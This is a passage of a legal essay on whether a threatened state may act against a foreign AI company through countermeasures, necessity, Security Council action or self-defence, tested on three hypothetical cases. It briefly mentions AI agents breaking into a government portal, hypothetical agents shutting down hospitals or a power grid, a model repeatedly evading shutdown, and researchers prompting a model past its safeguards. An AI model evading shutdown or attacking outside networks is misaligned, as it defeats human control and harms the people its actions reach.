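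She also recommends a new multilateral system of export controls for AI and investment in defences against AI weapons, which she expects to reach poorer countries as richer ones develop them. She concedes that multilateral export controls are voluntary, that Russia and China might not join, and that earlier controls on intrusion software caused confusion. Since she wrote, the United States has shown that export controls can also stop a company's product.

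### A host that disputes the danger

A government may be able to stop the company but decline to because it thinks V is wrong about the danger. In the usual cases of unwillingness, the host knows that a group is attacking its neighbour and shelters it anyway. H may instead have examined the company's system and concluded that it is safe, or it may accept some risk because it thinks the benefits are worth it.

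Many governments also want AI projects for their own sake. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki 2026) cites a count, as of January 2026, of nearly 130 national initiatives in more than 50 countries to build AI capabilities independent of foreign control. Britain has described computing infrastructure for AI as "critical strategic assets". H might therefore regard V's request as an attempt to hold back a competitor.

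Whether H counts as "unwilling" depends on what V asks it to do. If the company's agents are shutting down V's hospitals, V has evidence that H can check, such as network records and the times of the failures. If H sees this evidence and still refuses to act, V can fairly call it unwilling. If V instead asks H to stop a training run because the finished system may escape control, H can reply that V has shown no attack. In that case H is unwilling to regulate as V would like, but it has not refused to stop an armed attack.

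V cannot use H's refusal to close the project as proof that the project is dangerous. If V could treat H as unwilling because, in V's view, any responsible government would have closed the project, H could avoid a strike only by agreeing with V. Deeks's reasonable-state standard guards against this, because experts disagree so widely about advanced AI that V could hardly show that every reasonable state would reject H's plan.

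A government could also use a sham review to avoid acting. V would have good grounds for suspicion if H refused to look at the evidence, relied only on the company's assurances, or gave no reasons. Other states can judge these signs more easily than they can judge whether a model is dangerous. H would be in a much stronger position if it had tested the system itself or let outside experts do so.

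### What the American and European governments can do

The American government has already forced one leading AI company to withdraw a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to that model and to Mythos 5, a restricted version, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), a source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to comply.

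The order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 into producing information useful for cyberattacks. The White House and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive had refused. Anthropic called the finding a narrow bypass of its safeguards. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company also said competing models had the same flaw.

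If Washington can make a company switch off a model in an evening, it can hardly claim to be unable to act when a foreign state asks it to stop an American system that is attacking hospitals. But the case is limited evidence of American power, because the order restricted who could use the models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. The order also rested on national security and aimed to keep foreigners from using the models, so Washington might act more slowly if the danger threatened only V.

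Since then the administration has relied mainly on the companies' cooperation. In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. In September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes the same approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits, and a board committee to review the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that a new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

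The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, according to the law firm, but Trump and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission have promised to enforce existing laws strictly, and the new task force will consider how liability law could apply to AI companies. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for parts of the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of December, and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

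V could argue that a voluntary accord shows unwillingness. The argument is weak if the companies keep their promises and no attack is under way, because V would be objecting to the American choice of policy. It is stronger if a system is doing serious harm abroad and Washington's only answer is that the company's auditor will look into it. Washington might also tell V in good faith that nothing is wrong and be mistaken. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* cites a report that Washington will depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems independently.

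The European Union has more formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also apply to foreign companies that offer their models in the EU.

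A host in the EU could therefore point to a legal procedure for dealing with V's complaint, and V would have to show that using it would not be enough. Because the EU is not a state, the test would apply to the member hosting the company, such as France, but V would have to count the Commission's powers as part of what France could call on. The AI Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, however. If a company in France were training an unreleased system, the Commission would have much less power to intervene, and France would have to rely on its own laws.

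The American government has fewer rules written for AI but has acted quickly under its export laws, while the Commission has detailed powers that are still new. Both governments' powers deal mainly with access to finished models. If a state feared the training itself, neither government would clearly have an established procedure for stopping it, although either could pass an emergency law. V could not call a capable legislature "unable" merely because it had not yet passed such a law.

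### If other states applied the test to Washington

The United States was the host in the *Caroline* affair and has since become the doctrine's leading user. Deeks expected in 2013 that other states would rarely accuse it of being unwilling or unable to stop a cyberattack, but thought it should prepare for the possibility. Other governments regarded the country as a major source of cyberattacks and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). She argued that Washington should seek consent wherever possible before acting in other countries' networks, so that foreign governments would come to it before acting against American networks.

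The 2026 agent incidents, in which an American company's agent got into an Australian government portal, make her warning more pressing. Suppose that an American system did far worse damage in V. The United States could not easily answer that the doctrine is not law, because it has told the Security Council that it is. V could quote several other American positions:

- It could say that any unlawful use of force justifies self-defence.
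- It could act without asking Washington first, as the United States did when it killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan.
- It could refuse an American offer of joint action, as the United States refused Syria's.

Washington would have to argue the facts instead. It could say that the company had caused an accident and switched the system off, or that the government was ready to order a shutdown. That would be a good answer in most cases, though the loose version of the test that has suited Washington abroad would weaken it. A stricter version would require a state to ask the host to act, and to give the host's reasonable plan a chance, before striking. The United States would be well protected under that version because it has police, technical experts and a record of forcing a company to act.

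V would also need a way to make its request. China could use the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up. Other governments would have to use ordinary diplomatic contacts, which may be too slow if a system is causing damage by the minute. If the United States offered such a channel to other states, one that attacked without using it would find it harder to call Washington unwilling.

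Few states would bomb a data centre in the United States, which could retaliate with overwhelming force and veto any resolution against itself. Deeks thought a cyber operation much more likely. If V broke into the company's network and secretly copied or corrupted its model, without damaging any equipment, the United States would struggle to name the rule V had broken. Kurosaki explains that Washington has avoided saying whether every unauthorised intrusion into a country's networks violates its sovereignty, because such a rule would restrict American spying. France and the African Union say that every such intrusion does, so they would have a clearer complaint. Britain has declined to accept that any such rule exists, so it would have even less ground for complaint than the United States.

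V might also look for the same company's servers in a weaker country. American firms run much of the data centre capacity outside the United States, and a small host is less able to retaliate. The legal test would then apply to that host, even though V's complaint was about a company in California. The host could meet the test by cutting power to the building, which would stop the work there but not at the company's other sites. It should not lose its protection because the United States failed to act, since the doctrine requires a failure by the host itself.

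## What can a threatened state lawfully do without the doctrine?

Without the doctrine, V can still demand that H control the company, retaliate without force if H does not, plead necessity, or ask the Security Council to act. V does not have to prove an armed attack to do any of these, so it could act while the company is still building its system. But only the Council has undisputed power to authorise V to bomb the data centre.

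### The duty to control private activity

A state can meet its duty of due diligence and still fail to prevent harm. The duty comes partly from a dispute over warships that private British yards built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. One of them, the *Alabama*, sailed in July 1862 after the American minister in London had warned the British government about it. The ship took on its guns abroad and destroyed dozens of Union merchant vessels. In 1872 an arbitral tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million.

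The tribunal held that a neutral state must exercise diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for the states at war. Blum and Goldberg (2022), in *The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine*, read this as weighing the burden of acting against the harm of doing nothing. The tribunal also rejected Britain's excuse that its laws gave it too little power to stop the ships. Both points would help V, because H would owe more care the more harm the company's system could do, and H could not plead that its parliament had never passed an AI law. But the tribunal applied rules that the two governments had agreed on beforehand, and Britain denied that those rules had been law in 1862.

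The International Court of Justice stated the duty more generally in *Corfu Channel*. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The Court did not establish who had laid them, but concluded that nobody could have done so without Albania's knowledge. It held that a state is obliged "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights, and that Albania should have warned the ships.

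Blum and Goldberg derive three conditions for a breach from this judgment and later ones: the state had notice of the threat, was able to deal with it, and did not act diligently. Notice includes what the government ought to have known. A nineteenth-century commission on claims between the United States and Venezuela said that a series of similar, notorious acts raises a presumption that the authorities knew about them. After the agent break-ins of 2026, H could hardly claim not to know that AI agents can attack other people's computers.

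Capacity here means the practical ability to act. In *Armed Activities*, the Court did not treat the Congolese government's inaction in remote, largely ungoverned mountains as tolerance of the rebels there. H has no such excuse if its police can reach the data centre by road. The legal scholar Kimberley Trapp argues that states have had less discretion in how they deal with terrorism since 2001, partly because more outside help is available. By the same reasoning, H would find it harder to plead incapacity if V had offered it engineers and evidence. Blum and Goldberg caution that no court has adopted Trapp's view.

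### Pollution across borders

A dangerous AI project has more in common with a polluting factory than with a rebel camp, because its owners want to make a product and the harm is a side effect. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops and forests in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It then set operating rules for the smelter, including limits on its sulphur emissions and instruments to record them. V could ask for a similar arrangement in which the company kept working under inspection. But V may have only a forecast of harm, whereas the smelter had already caused damage when the tribunal ruled.

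The Court dealt with future risk in *Pulp Mills* (2010), after Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised foreign companies to build pulp mills on a river the two countries share. It held that general international law now requires a state to assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border, and that due diligence means enforcing the rules against private operators as well as passing them. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duties to inform and negotiate with Argentina before authorising the mills. But Argentina had not proved that the one working mill was harming the river, so the Court let it stay open.

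The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm turn these ideas into a procedure. A state should require prior authorisation for hazardous activities, assess the risk, and notify and consult the states that may be harmed. "Risk" includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people worried about advanced AI describe its danger. But the draft articles are not a treaty, and they apply only to harm caused by an activity's "physical consequences", so they may not cover a model that shuts down hospitals by sending commands over a network.

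### Does the duty bind in cyberspace?

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts through computer networks, but called this a voluntary norm. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan treat it as a binding legal duty. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have said either that state practice does not yet establish such a duty or that they are not convinced it exists.

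The *Tallinn Manual* experts consider the duty binding but narrow. They think H must act once it knows that someone is using its territory for a cyber operation with serious adverse consequences for V, but need not monitor its networks or take general precautions. On this view, H would have to shut down agents that were attacking V's hospitals, but would not have to inspect a laboratory whose system had attacked nobody. Other writers would make states strictly liable for any cyberattack from their territory, but Blum and Goldberg say no international instrument or ruling has adopted this proposal.

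Britain and New Zealand doubt only whether a specific rule for cyberspace exists. V could reply that the general duty in *Corfu Channel* is enough, because it covers serious harm by any means.

If a court applied both the general duty and the pollution cases to AI, H might have to:

- require a licence for the largest AI projects, as many governments do for chemical plants
- make the company test its system for dangerous abilities and report the results
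- notify V of a project or an incident that could seriously harm it, and consult V about the risk
- investigate evidence that V supplies
- order a shutdown if the system is harming V.

The duty to order a shutdown has the firmest support. The duties to license and test extend pollution law by analogy, and no international court has yet applied them to software. None of them requires H to ban advanced AI just because V thinks it should.

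V could sue H for a breach only if H accepted a court's jurisdiction. The *Alabama* and *Trail Smelter* tribunals existed because both governments had agreed to them. And the usual remedy is reparation after the damage, which is of little use against a catastrophe.

### Countermeasures

If H breaks its duty, V may take countermeasures. The International Law Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001) contains the rules, in its articles on state responsibility. The General Assembly took note of the articles that December. They are not a treaty, but international courts and tribunals regularly cite them.

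As a countermeasure, V might suspend the landing rights of H's airlines under an aviation treaty, or freeze assets of H's government that would normally be immune. V must first call on H to comply, and it should normally give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. The measures must be proportionate to V's injury and reversible as far as possible. V may not use them to punish H, and must lift them once H complies.

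V can take countermeasures only in response to a breach by H, not to the company's conduct alone. If H has supervised the company carefully and the system does harm anyway, H has committed no breach, so V cannot take countermeasures. If V takes them and a court later finds that H had met its duty, V acted unlawfully, even if it sincerely believed that H was in breach.

Countermeasures may not involve force. Even before the Commission wrote that rule down, the Court left wronged states little room for self-help in *Corfu Channel*. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence. The Court declared that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, though it treated Albania's own failure as a mitigating circumstance. V would have a weaker excuse for an air strike, since it would be destroying a building rather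 than removing mines.

V might instead disable the company's servers remotely. States disagree about whether an unauthorised intrusion that causes no damage is unlawful. If it is, V can justify it as a countermeasure only if H broke its own duty first, so the answer again depends on whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. A week-long lockout would be easier to reverse than deletion of the model's weights. An operation that wrecked the machines could count as force.

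If H has committed no breach, V is left with retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that break no legal obligation. Kurosaki gives sanctions and the expulsion of diplomats as examples, and says such measures are often inadequate. They may work better against an AI company, because large projects need advanced chips that only a few countries can make. Refusing to sell those chips could slow a project that was still expanding, but not one that already had its hardware.

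The articles leave open whether states that have suffered no injury may take countermeasures. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many governments that were not under attack froze Russian central bank reserves, and advocates of such countermeasures cite this as supporting state practice. V's allies would have to rely on this unsettled legal basis, and V might too if it fears a worldwide catastrophe from a project that has so far injured nobody.

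### The plea of necessity

A threatened state may plead necessity even if there has been no attack and H has breached no obligation. Under Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, necessity may excuse an otherwise unlawful act if the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it wrongs or of the international community. The peril can be unintended, and it can come from a flood, an oil spill or a machine.

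The Commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-flagged oil tanker that ran aground outside British territorial waters in March 1967 and began to leak. After other methods failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and no government protested. V could cite this as proof that a state may destroy a foreign company's property to stop a disaster. But the wreck lay on the high seas and oil was already spreading, whereas the data centre stands on H's soil, and both H and the company want to keep it.

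In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice explained when a peril is imminent. Hungary had abandoned its part of a Danube dam project it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia, because it feared damage to the region's water and wildlife. The Court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if its distance does not make it less certain. It rejected Hungary's plea because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to respond.

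This test fits V's fears much better than the armed-attack tests, which require an attacker who has decided to strike. V would need to show only that a disaster was coming, but with near certainty, which is hard while experts disagree about the danger. The Commission's commentary does allow some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. V would have its best chance if the company's own tests had shown the system repeatedly evading shutdown and attacking outside networks.

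V's act must also be the only way to avert the peril. V cannot plead necessity if H would order a shutdown or accept effective joint inspections, even if those alternatives are slower or cost more. A state also loses the plea if it contributed to the situation. The company could point out that V had sold it the chips, or that V's own laboratories were racing to build the same kind of system.

According to the commentary, V's interest must also outweigh all others, including H's, on a reasonable assessment and not just in V's opinion. If V could prove that its population's survival was at stake, that would outweigh the value of a data centre. Blum and Goldberg acknowledge that entering another state's territory without permission may itself seriously impair an essential interest, which would defeat the plea.

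### Can necessity excuse force?

Necessity cannot justify aggression, such as a large bombing campaign, because Article 26 allows no excuse for breaching a peremptory norm. Lawyers disagree about whether necessity can excuse lesser force.

Roberto Ago, the Commission's special rapporteur, suggested in 1980 that necessity might sometimes excuse a less serious incursion. His examples were a raid to stop an armed group preparing to attack, the pursuit of fugitives across a border, and the rescue of a state's own nationals. Each would be brief and would aim only to remove the danger. Louise Arimatsu also accepts the plea of necessity for border crossings, but only against an extremely grave threat. Her example is the invasion of Afghanistan after the attacks of September 2001.

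Tom Ruys and Olivier Corten reject this. Ruys describes the Charter's rules on force as a closed system, in which Article 51 governs self-defence and a general plea of necessity cannot add another exception. Corten points out that necessity normally restrains self-defence and does not create a right to use force. If they are right, necessity could not excuse even a single missile strike.

V's case for bombing on this ground is weak. A night raid on an empty data centre would match Ago's description because it would be short and limited in aim. But his examples do not include destroying a business that operates lawfully in the host state, and even Arimatsu's wider reading excludes most of the strikes that states have justified as self-defence against terrorists.

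The plea of necessity is more useful for acts short of force, which Article 26 does not rule out. V could rely on it to excuse a cyber operation that paused the company's system without damaging anything, even if H had met its duty of due diligence. Germany and the Netherlands accept that necessity can justify a response to a serious cyber operation in exceptional cases. Necessity would then cover the one situation that countermeasures cannot, in which a careful host has lost control of a dangerous company.

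### Blum and Goldberg's argument from private law

Gabriella Blum and John Goldberg, Harvard law professors, argue that the unwilling-or-unable doctrine should be based on necessity. They think self-defence justifies force against an attacker, but not force on the land of a state that has attacked nobody. They assume that some version of the doctrine is valid and ask what a state that relies on it owes the host state.

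To answer this, they look at when Anglo-American law lets one person enter another's land without permission, starting with the right to stop a nuisance. If an upstairs neighbour leaves the bath running, floods the flat below and refuses to help, the person downstairs may break in and turn off the water, and owes nothing for the broken door. They reject the comparison because the upstairs neighbour caused the flood, but the host state did not carry out the attack.

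Blum and Goldberg prefer the rule from *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, which the Minnesota Supreme Court decided in 1910. A ship's master kept his vessel tied to a dock during a storm, after his right to stay had ended, and the ship battered the dock. The court thought he had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay for the damage. They conclude that a threatened state may likewise enter the host's territory in an emergency, but must pay for what it damages.

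Under Blum and Goldberg's proposal, the threatened state would owe compensation for all material harm, including bystanders' losses, except harm to the source of the threat. It might also owe something, as a matter of fairness, for violating the host's sovereignty. The host would lose its claim only if it had been "unwilling" in a narrow sense, close to deliberate indifference to its duty to prevent attacks. A government with good domestic reasons for not acting would count as "unable" and could still claim compensation. Blum and Goldberg would have the United States pay Pakistan for damage from the bin Laden raid even if some Pakistani officials had known where he was.

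A state with a valid excuse may still owe compensation, though many international lawyers think it owes nothing because it has done no wrong. Blum and Goldberg cite Article 27, which leaves open the question of compensation for material loss. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, Hungary pleaded necessity but conceded that this would not free it from paying. In 2005 the arbitral tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* found that a successful plea of necessity would not remove the duty to compensate.

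Blum and Goldberg's argument fits a hazardous activity better than self-defence does in one way. The danger in *Vincent* came from a storm, so V could rely on the argument without treating careless engineers as attackers. Compensation also suits a dispute over risk. If H had examined the system honestly and disagreed with V, it could claim payment, and V would bear some of the cost of acting on a forecast that might be wrong. Blum and Goldberg doubt that having to pay would change many decisions to strike, though they suggest it might discourage strikes of little value.

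The analogy is less helpful on who should be paid. Blum and Goldberg exclude the attackers' own facilities from compensation, which makes sense for a terrorist camp. Under the same rule, the neighbours would receive compensation for windows broken in V's strike, but the company would receive nothing for a lawful business worth billions. Anyone drafting a rule for hazardous activities would have to decide whether a company that had attacked nobody should bear that loss, particularly if the system later proved harmless.

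V might instead compare its strike to burning down a house to stop a fire from destroying the town. In American law, a person who does this usually owes the owner nothing. V could make this comparison if the system threatened everyone, including H's own citizens. Blum and Goldberg reject this model because states mostly strike in their own interest, and they warn that it would tempt governments to present self-interested strikes as a service to the world.

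They also ask whether the doctrine's logic would let a state bomb a foreign chemical plant that threatened irreversible environmental damage. They call this an extreme case and leave the question open, though it is closer to V's situation than any terrorist camp. They note that international law has so far been reluctant to let non-military threats justify violating another state's sovereignty, and they concede that critics are right to fear the doctrine's spread to drug addiction or pandemics. Their argument gives V a better description of its problem, but it does not overcome the Article 26 objection, because it assumes that force is sometimes permissible and concentrates on what follows from that.

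### The Security Council

The Security Council has interpreted its power to act on a "threat to the peace" broadly. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although there had been no armed attack. It could likewise declare an AI system that might spread across the world's networks a threat to the peace, and then order H to close the project or authorise V to bomb it. Blum and Goldberg write that a state acting within such an authorisation is safe from any accusation of aggression.

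The Council can also require all states to control private actors. Besides recognising the right of self-defence, Resolution 1373 obliges governments to stop the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540 (2004) does something similar for weapons of mass destruction, and followed the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan. It requires every state to:

- withhold support from non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
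- pass and enforce laws against such attempts
- account for and guard related materials, and control their export.

A resolution on AI could similarly require states to license the largest training runs, protect model weights from theft and report serious incidents. V could then point to a specific obligation that H had broken, instead of arguing about what due diligence means, and could take countermeasures if H refused to comply.

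Such a resolution could not simply copy Resolution 1540, however, because that resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity that is not acting under a state's lawful authority. A smuggler fits that definition, but a company that H has licensed to build AI might not. Resolution 1540 also depends on governments to carry it out, and many have been slow to do so. It does not authorise V to use force to enforce it. When the Council adopted it, Britain assured other members that the resolution did not authorise action against states or private groups on another country's territory.

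The veto is the main obstacle to Security Council action, because the United States and China, both permanent members, host most of the leading AI companies. The Council could probably act against a small host with no powerful allies, but not against an American or Chinese project over the host's objection. A general resolution stands a better chance, because it would not single out any country. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously when all five permanent members wanted to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups, but an AI resolution would call on some of them to restrict their own companies.

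If a veto blocks the Council, V can take the matter to the General Assembly, which may recommend sanctions or other collective measures but cannot order them. Since 2022 the Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto. A large vote in V's favor would not make a strike lawful, but it could help V persuade other governments to cut off the company's supplies.

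## What would the law say in three concrete cases?

If a veto blocks the Security Council and H refuses to act, V has to decide for itself whether a strike would be lawful self-defence. Three hypothetical cases show how far the answer depends on the facts:

- Case A: a company in H is training a model that V and several other governments think could kill everyone. H has a capable government and has joined no AI agreement. The model has harmed no one. V asks H to stop the training, and H refuses because its own experts disagree about the danger.
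- Case B: a company in H runs AI agents that cause a power-grid failure in V while doing unrelated work, and 200 people die. V sends H records that trace the failure to the agents and asks H to switch them off. H could do so but lets them run.
- Case C: an armed group holds a region that H's government no longer controls. The group uses its own computing cluster to direct attacks that kill people in V. H replies that its forces cannot reach the area.

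Each case can be judged by three standards. The strict reading of Article 51 allows force only after an armed attack that is legally H's own. The unwilling-or-unable doctrine, as Deeks states it, also allows force after attacks by private groups that H will not or cannot stop. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow strikes before any attack, to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

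### Which steps are settled

V's argument has to pass through the same steps in every case:

| Step | Settled law | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | V needs one before it can use force in self-defence | How grave it must be, and whether V may act before it happens |
| Who committed it | An attack that H's forces carry out, or that H directs or controls, is H's own | Whether a private group's attack is enough by itself |
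| Request to H | V must look for peaceful ways to end the threat | When V may strike without asking H |
| Unwilling or unable | V may not use force in H if H is willing and able to end the threat | Whether H's failure gives V any right to strike |
| Necessity | V may use force only if nothing else would work | Whether V may act to prevent later attacks or only to stop the present one |
| Proportionality | V must limit the force it uses | Whether V must also weigh the harm to others |
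| Report | V must report to the Security Council immediately | How much a missing report counts against V |

Most of these points appear in the International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018). A committee of specialists from more than twenty countries wrote the report, and not every member accepted every formulation.

No court or government has applied these steps to a strike on an AI company, so the verdicts on cases A and B are inferences from the law on armies, militias and accidents. The verdict on case C relies less on inference because the case resembles what states did in Syria and northern Iraq.

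| Case | Strict reading | Doctrine as Deeks states it | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: feared model, no harm | Unlawful: no armed attack | Unlawful: no armed attack | Allowed as a last resort, or sooner in an emergency |
| B: deadly agents that H lets run | Unlawful: the attack is not H's | Lawful if the agents still endanger lives and only force will stop them | Covered only if the company is also pursuing superintelligence |
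| C: armed group's cluster | Unlawful without H's consent: the attack is not H's | Lawful if destroying the cluster would curb the attacks | Covered only if the group is also pursuing superintelligence |

### Case A: a feared model and no harm

In Case A, V does not meet the armed-attack requirement. On the strict reading, V would need an attack that has already happened. Deeks's test also starts from an attack that has occurred, with further attacks to come.

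V's best argument is that an attack is imminent. The International Law Association called the law on this point unsettled, but saw reason to accept self-defence against a "specific imminent armed attack based on objectively verifiable indicators". V may be able to verify how large the training run is and when it will finish. Those facts would show that the company is building a powerful model, but not that anyone is about to attack V.

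V cannot make up for the lack of an armed attack by stressing how terrible the outcome would be. The Association treats necessity and proportionality as limits on force that already qualifies as self-defence, so they cannot justify force on their own. It describes proportionality as weighing the harm that force does against the value of stopping the attack. If V could weigh that harm against the death of everyone on earth, almost any strike on H would look proportionate, even if V thought the disaster unlikely. The armed attack requirement prevents V from using that calculation to justify a war.

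The standard of evidence raises a similar problem. Deeks suggests that a threatened state might need something close to "clear and convincing evidence" before acting, or that the standard might vary with the threat the state reasonably believes it faces. If the standard fell as the threat grew, governments with more extreme fears would need less proof.

V would also do badly on the later steps. The company could count as a non-state actor, because Deeks includes any private entity capable of an armed attack. But H has answered V's request with reasons and could stop the training if V persuaded it. V also has time for sanctions and diplomacy. In its report to the Security Council, V would have to identify an armed attack, and there is none.

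The draft treaty leads to the opposite result because it replaces the armed attack requirement with "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. If that is the company's aim, V could strike as a last resort, or sooner in an emergency. But H has not joined the treaty and keeps its rights under the UN Charter.

### Case B: agents that kill, and a host that lets them run

Case B probably passes the armed-attack step. The International Law Association found that in practice the threshold is "not markedly high" and that most uses of force likely to cause casualties or significant damage meet it. It also thought that hostile intent was probably not essential. On that view, 200 deaths would be enough. V would still have to persuade other governments that an unintended software failure is a use of force. Some lawyers also want a higher threshold when the attacker is a private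 group.

On the strict reading, V's case fails because the attack is not attributable to H. Tsagourias gives three ways private conduct can become a state's own: the state instructs, directs or controls the people responsible; those people exercise government powers because the official authorities are absent or have failed; or the state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own.

H did not direct the agents, and a software company is not standing in for H's government. The remaining basis for attributing the blackout to H is adoption, which Tsagourias interprets narrowly. He argues that the Palestinian Authority's silence did not amount to adopting Hamas's October 2023 attack, and that Iran would not have adopted it even if its president congratulated Hamas's leader, as reported. H's decision to leave the agents running is worse than silence, but H has not claimed the blackout as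 its own act.

The strict verdict could change if H's president praised the blackout and ordered the company to keep the agents running. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran after Iran's leaders approved it and decided to prolong it. If the same reasoning applied to H, V would be responding to H's own conduct and would not need the unwilling-or-unable doctrine.

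Under that doctrine, V passes the next two steps easily. It made a request and supplied evidence, and H could have acted but refused. Ohlin (2022) argues that an unwilling government's culpability helps to justify violating its sovereignty.

Necessity is much harder to show. The Association considers mistake or accident "highly relevant" here, since an accident may not happen again. If the power is back on, V must argue that self-defence includes preventing further attacks. The Association accepts this view if the attacks are likely to continue, but some lawyers would let V act only to stop an attack in progress. V would need engineering evidence that the agents are likely to cause another blackout.

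V would also have to consider other ways to protect itself, such as disconnecting the affected systems from outside networks or disabling the agents remotely. The Association does not require a state to try peaceful measures that are plainly futile, but the state must use any that would work. V could justify bombing only if the agents still threatened lives and peaceful measures had failed or could not work in time.

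Proportionality would then limit V to the servers running the agents, so it could not attack the company's headquarters or its unrelated data centres. V would also have to report the strike to the Council at once. The Association says a missing report does not make lawful self-defence unlawful, though it may be evidence that the state was not really defending itself. If the Council demanded an end to the violence and H shut the agents down, V could lose its right to continue using force.

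The 200 deaths make no difference under Article XII of the draft treaty, which covers only the development or deployment of superintelligence. If the company is an ordinary software business, V has to rely on the existing law of self-defence. The draft treaty therefore helps V most in case A, where no one has died.

### Case C: an armed group with its own computers

The attacks in case C plainly count as armed attacks if they are grave enough, but on the strict reading V again has to show that they are attributable to H. A state can be responsible for a group that exercises government powers when the official authorities are absent, but Tsagourias thinks this rule covers only temporary emergencies. In his view, it does not cover Hamas in Gaza, because Hamas's rule there was not temporary and Hamas had deliberately shut out the Palestinian Authority. By the same reasoning, H would not be responsible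 under this rule for a group that had seized territory from it.

Under the strict reading, V could strike only with H's consent. H might well give it, since the group has taken part of H's territory, so V should ask even if it expects to rely on the doctrine.

If H refuses, V has a strong argument that H is "unable" to act under the doctrine. Deeks notes that researchers publish a good deal about areas outside government control, so other states can check such a claim. She also found that when the United States and Turkey said that Cambodia and Iraq had lost control of certain areas, those governments accepted the facts. The Security Council did not condemn Turkey, although Turkey's legal justification was unclear.

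V has a weaker moral claim, however, if H is unable rather than unwilling to act. Ohlin argues that a government that cannot stop a terrorist threat is not culpable in the way an unwilling one is, so culpability cannot justify violating its sovereignty. He suggests that V and H might then have equal rights against each other. If he is right, H might not be obliged to stand aside even if V's strike were lawful.

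V would still have to show that bombing the cluster was necessary. If the group could direct its attacks just as well by telephone, destroying its computers would not protect anyone. If the attacks depended on the cluster, destroying it would probably be necessary, even if the group kept some ability to fight. Proportionality would allow V to destroy only what it needed to, for example the cluster but not the region's electricity supply.

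The AI adds little to the legal argument, because the conclusion would be the same if the group directed its attacks from an ordinary command post. Article XII would apply only if the group was also trying to build superintelligence.

### If a copy of the model exists elsewhere

Suppose another country, W, has a copy of the software. In case B, the verdict depends on whether that copy is running. If agents in W also threaten V's power grid, bombing the servers in H might not end the danger, and V would fail the necessity step. If the copy in W is not in use, a strike in H could still stop the agents that threaten V.

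V could not simply bomb W as well. The International Law Association says that a valid claim of self-defence in one state gives no automatic right to use force in another. V would have to ask W to act, then assess W's response. If the group in case C had a second cluster in W, V would need a separate justification for striking it. V could still strike the cluster in H if that would substantially reduce the group's attacks.

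In case A, a copy does not change the result under the strict reading or the doctrine, because there is still no armed attack. The copy would weaken V's argument under the draft treaty, which also requires a strike to be necessary. But the treaty would allow V to act against a project in W as well, if there was credible evidence that the project aimed at superintelligence.

### If the host offers inspections

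An offer of inspections could change the outcome in case B. If H suspends the agents while V's engineers examine them, the danger has stopped and force is unnecessary. If H lets the agents run during the inspection, V can still argue that H is unwilling to end the threat.

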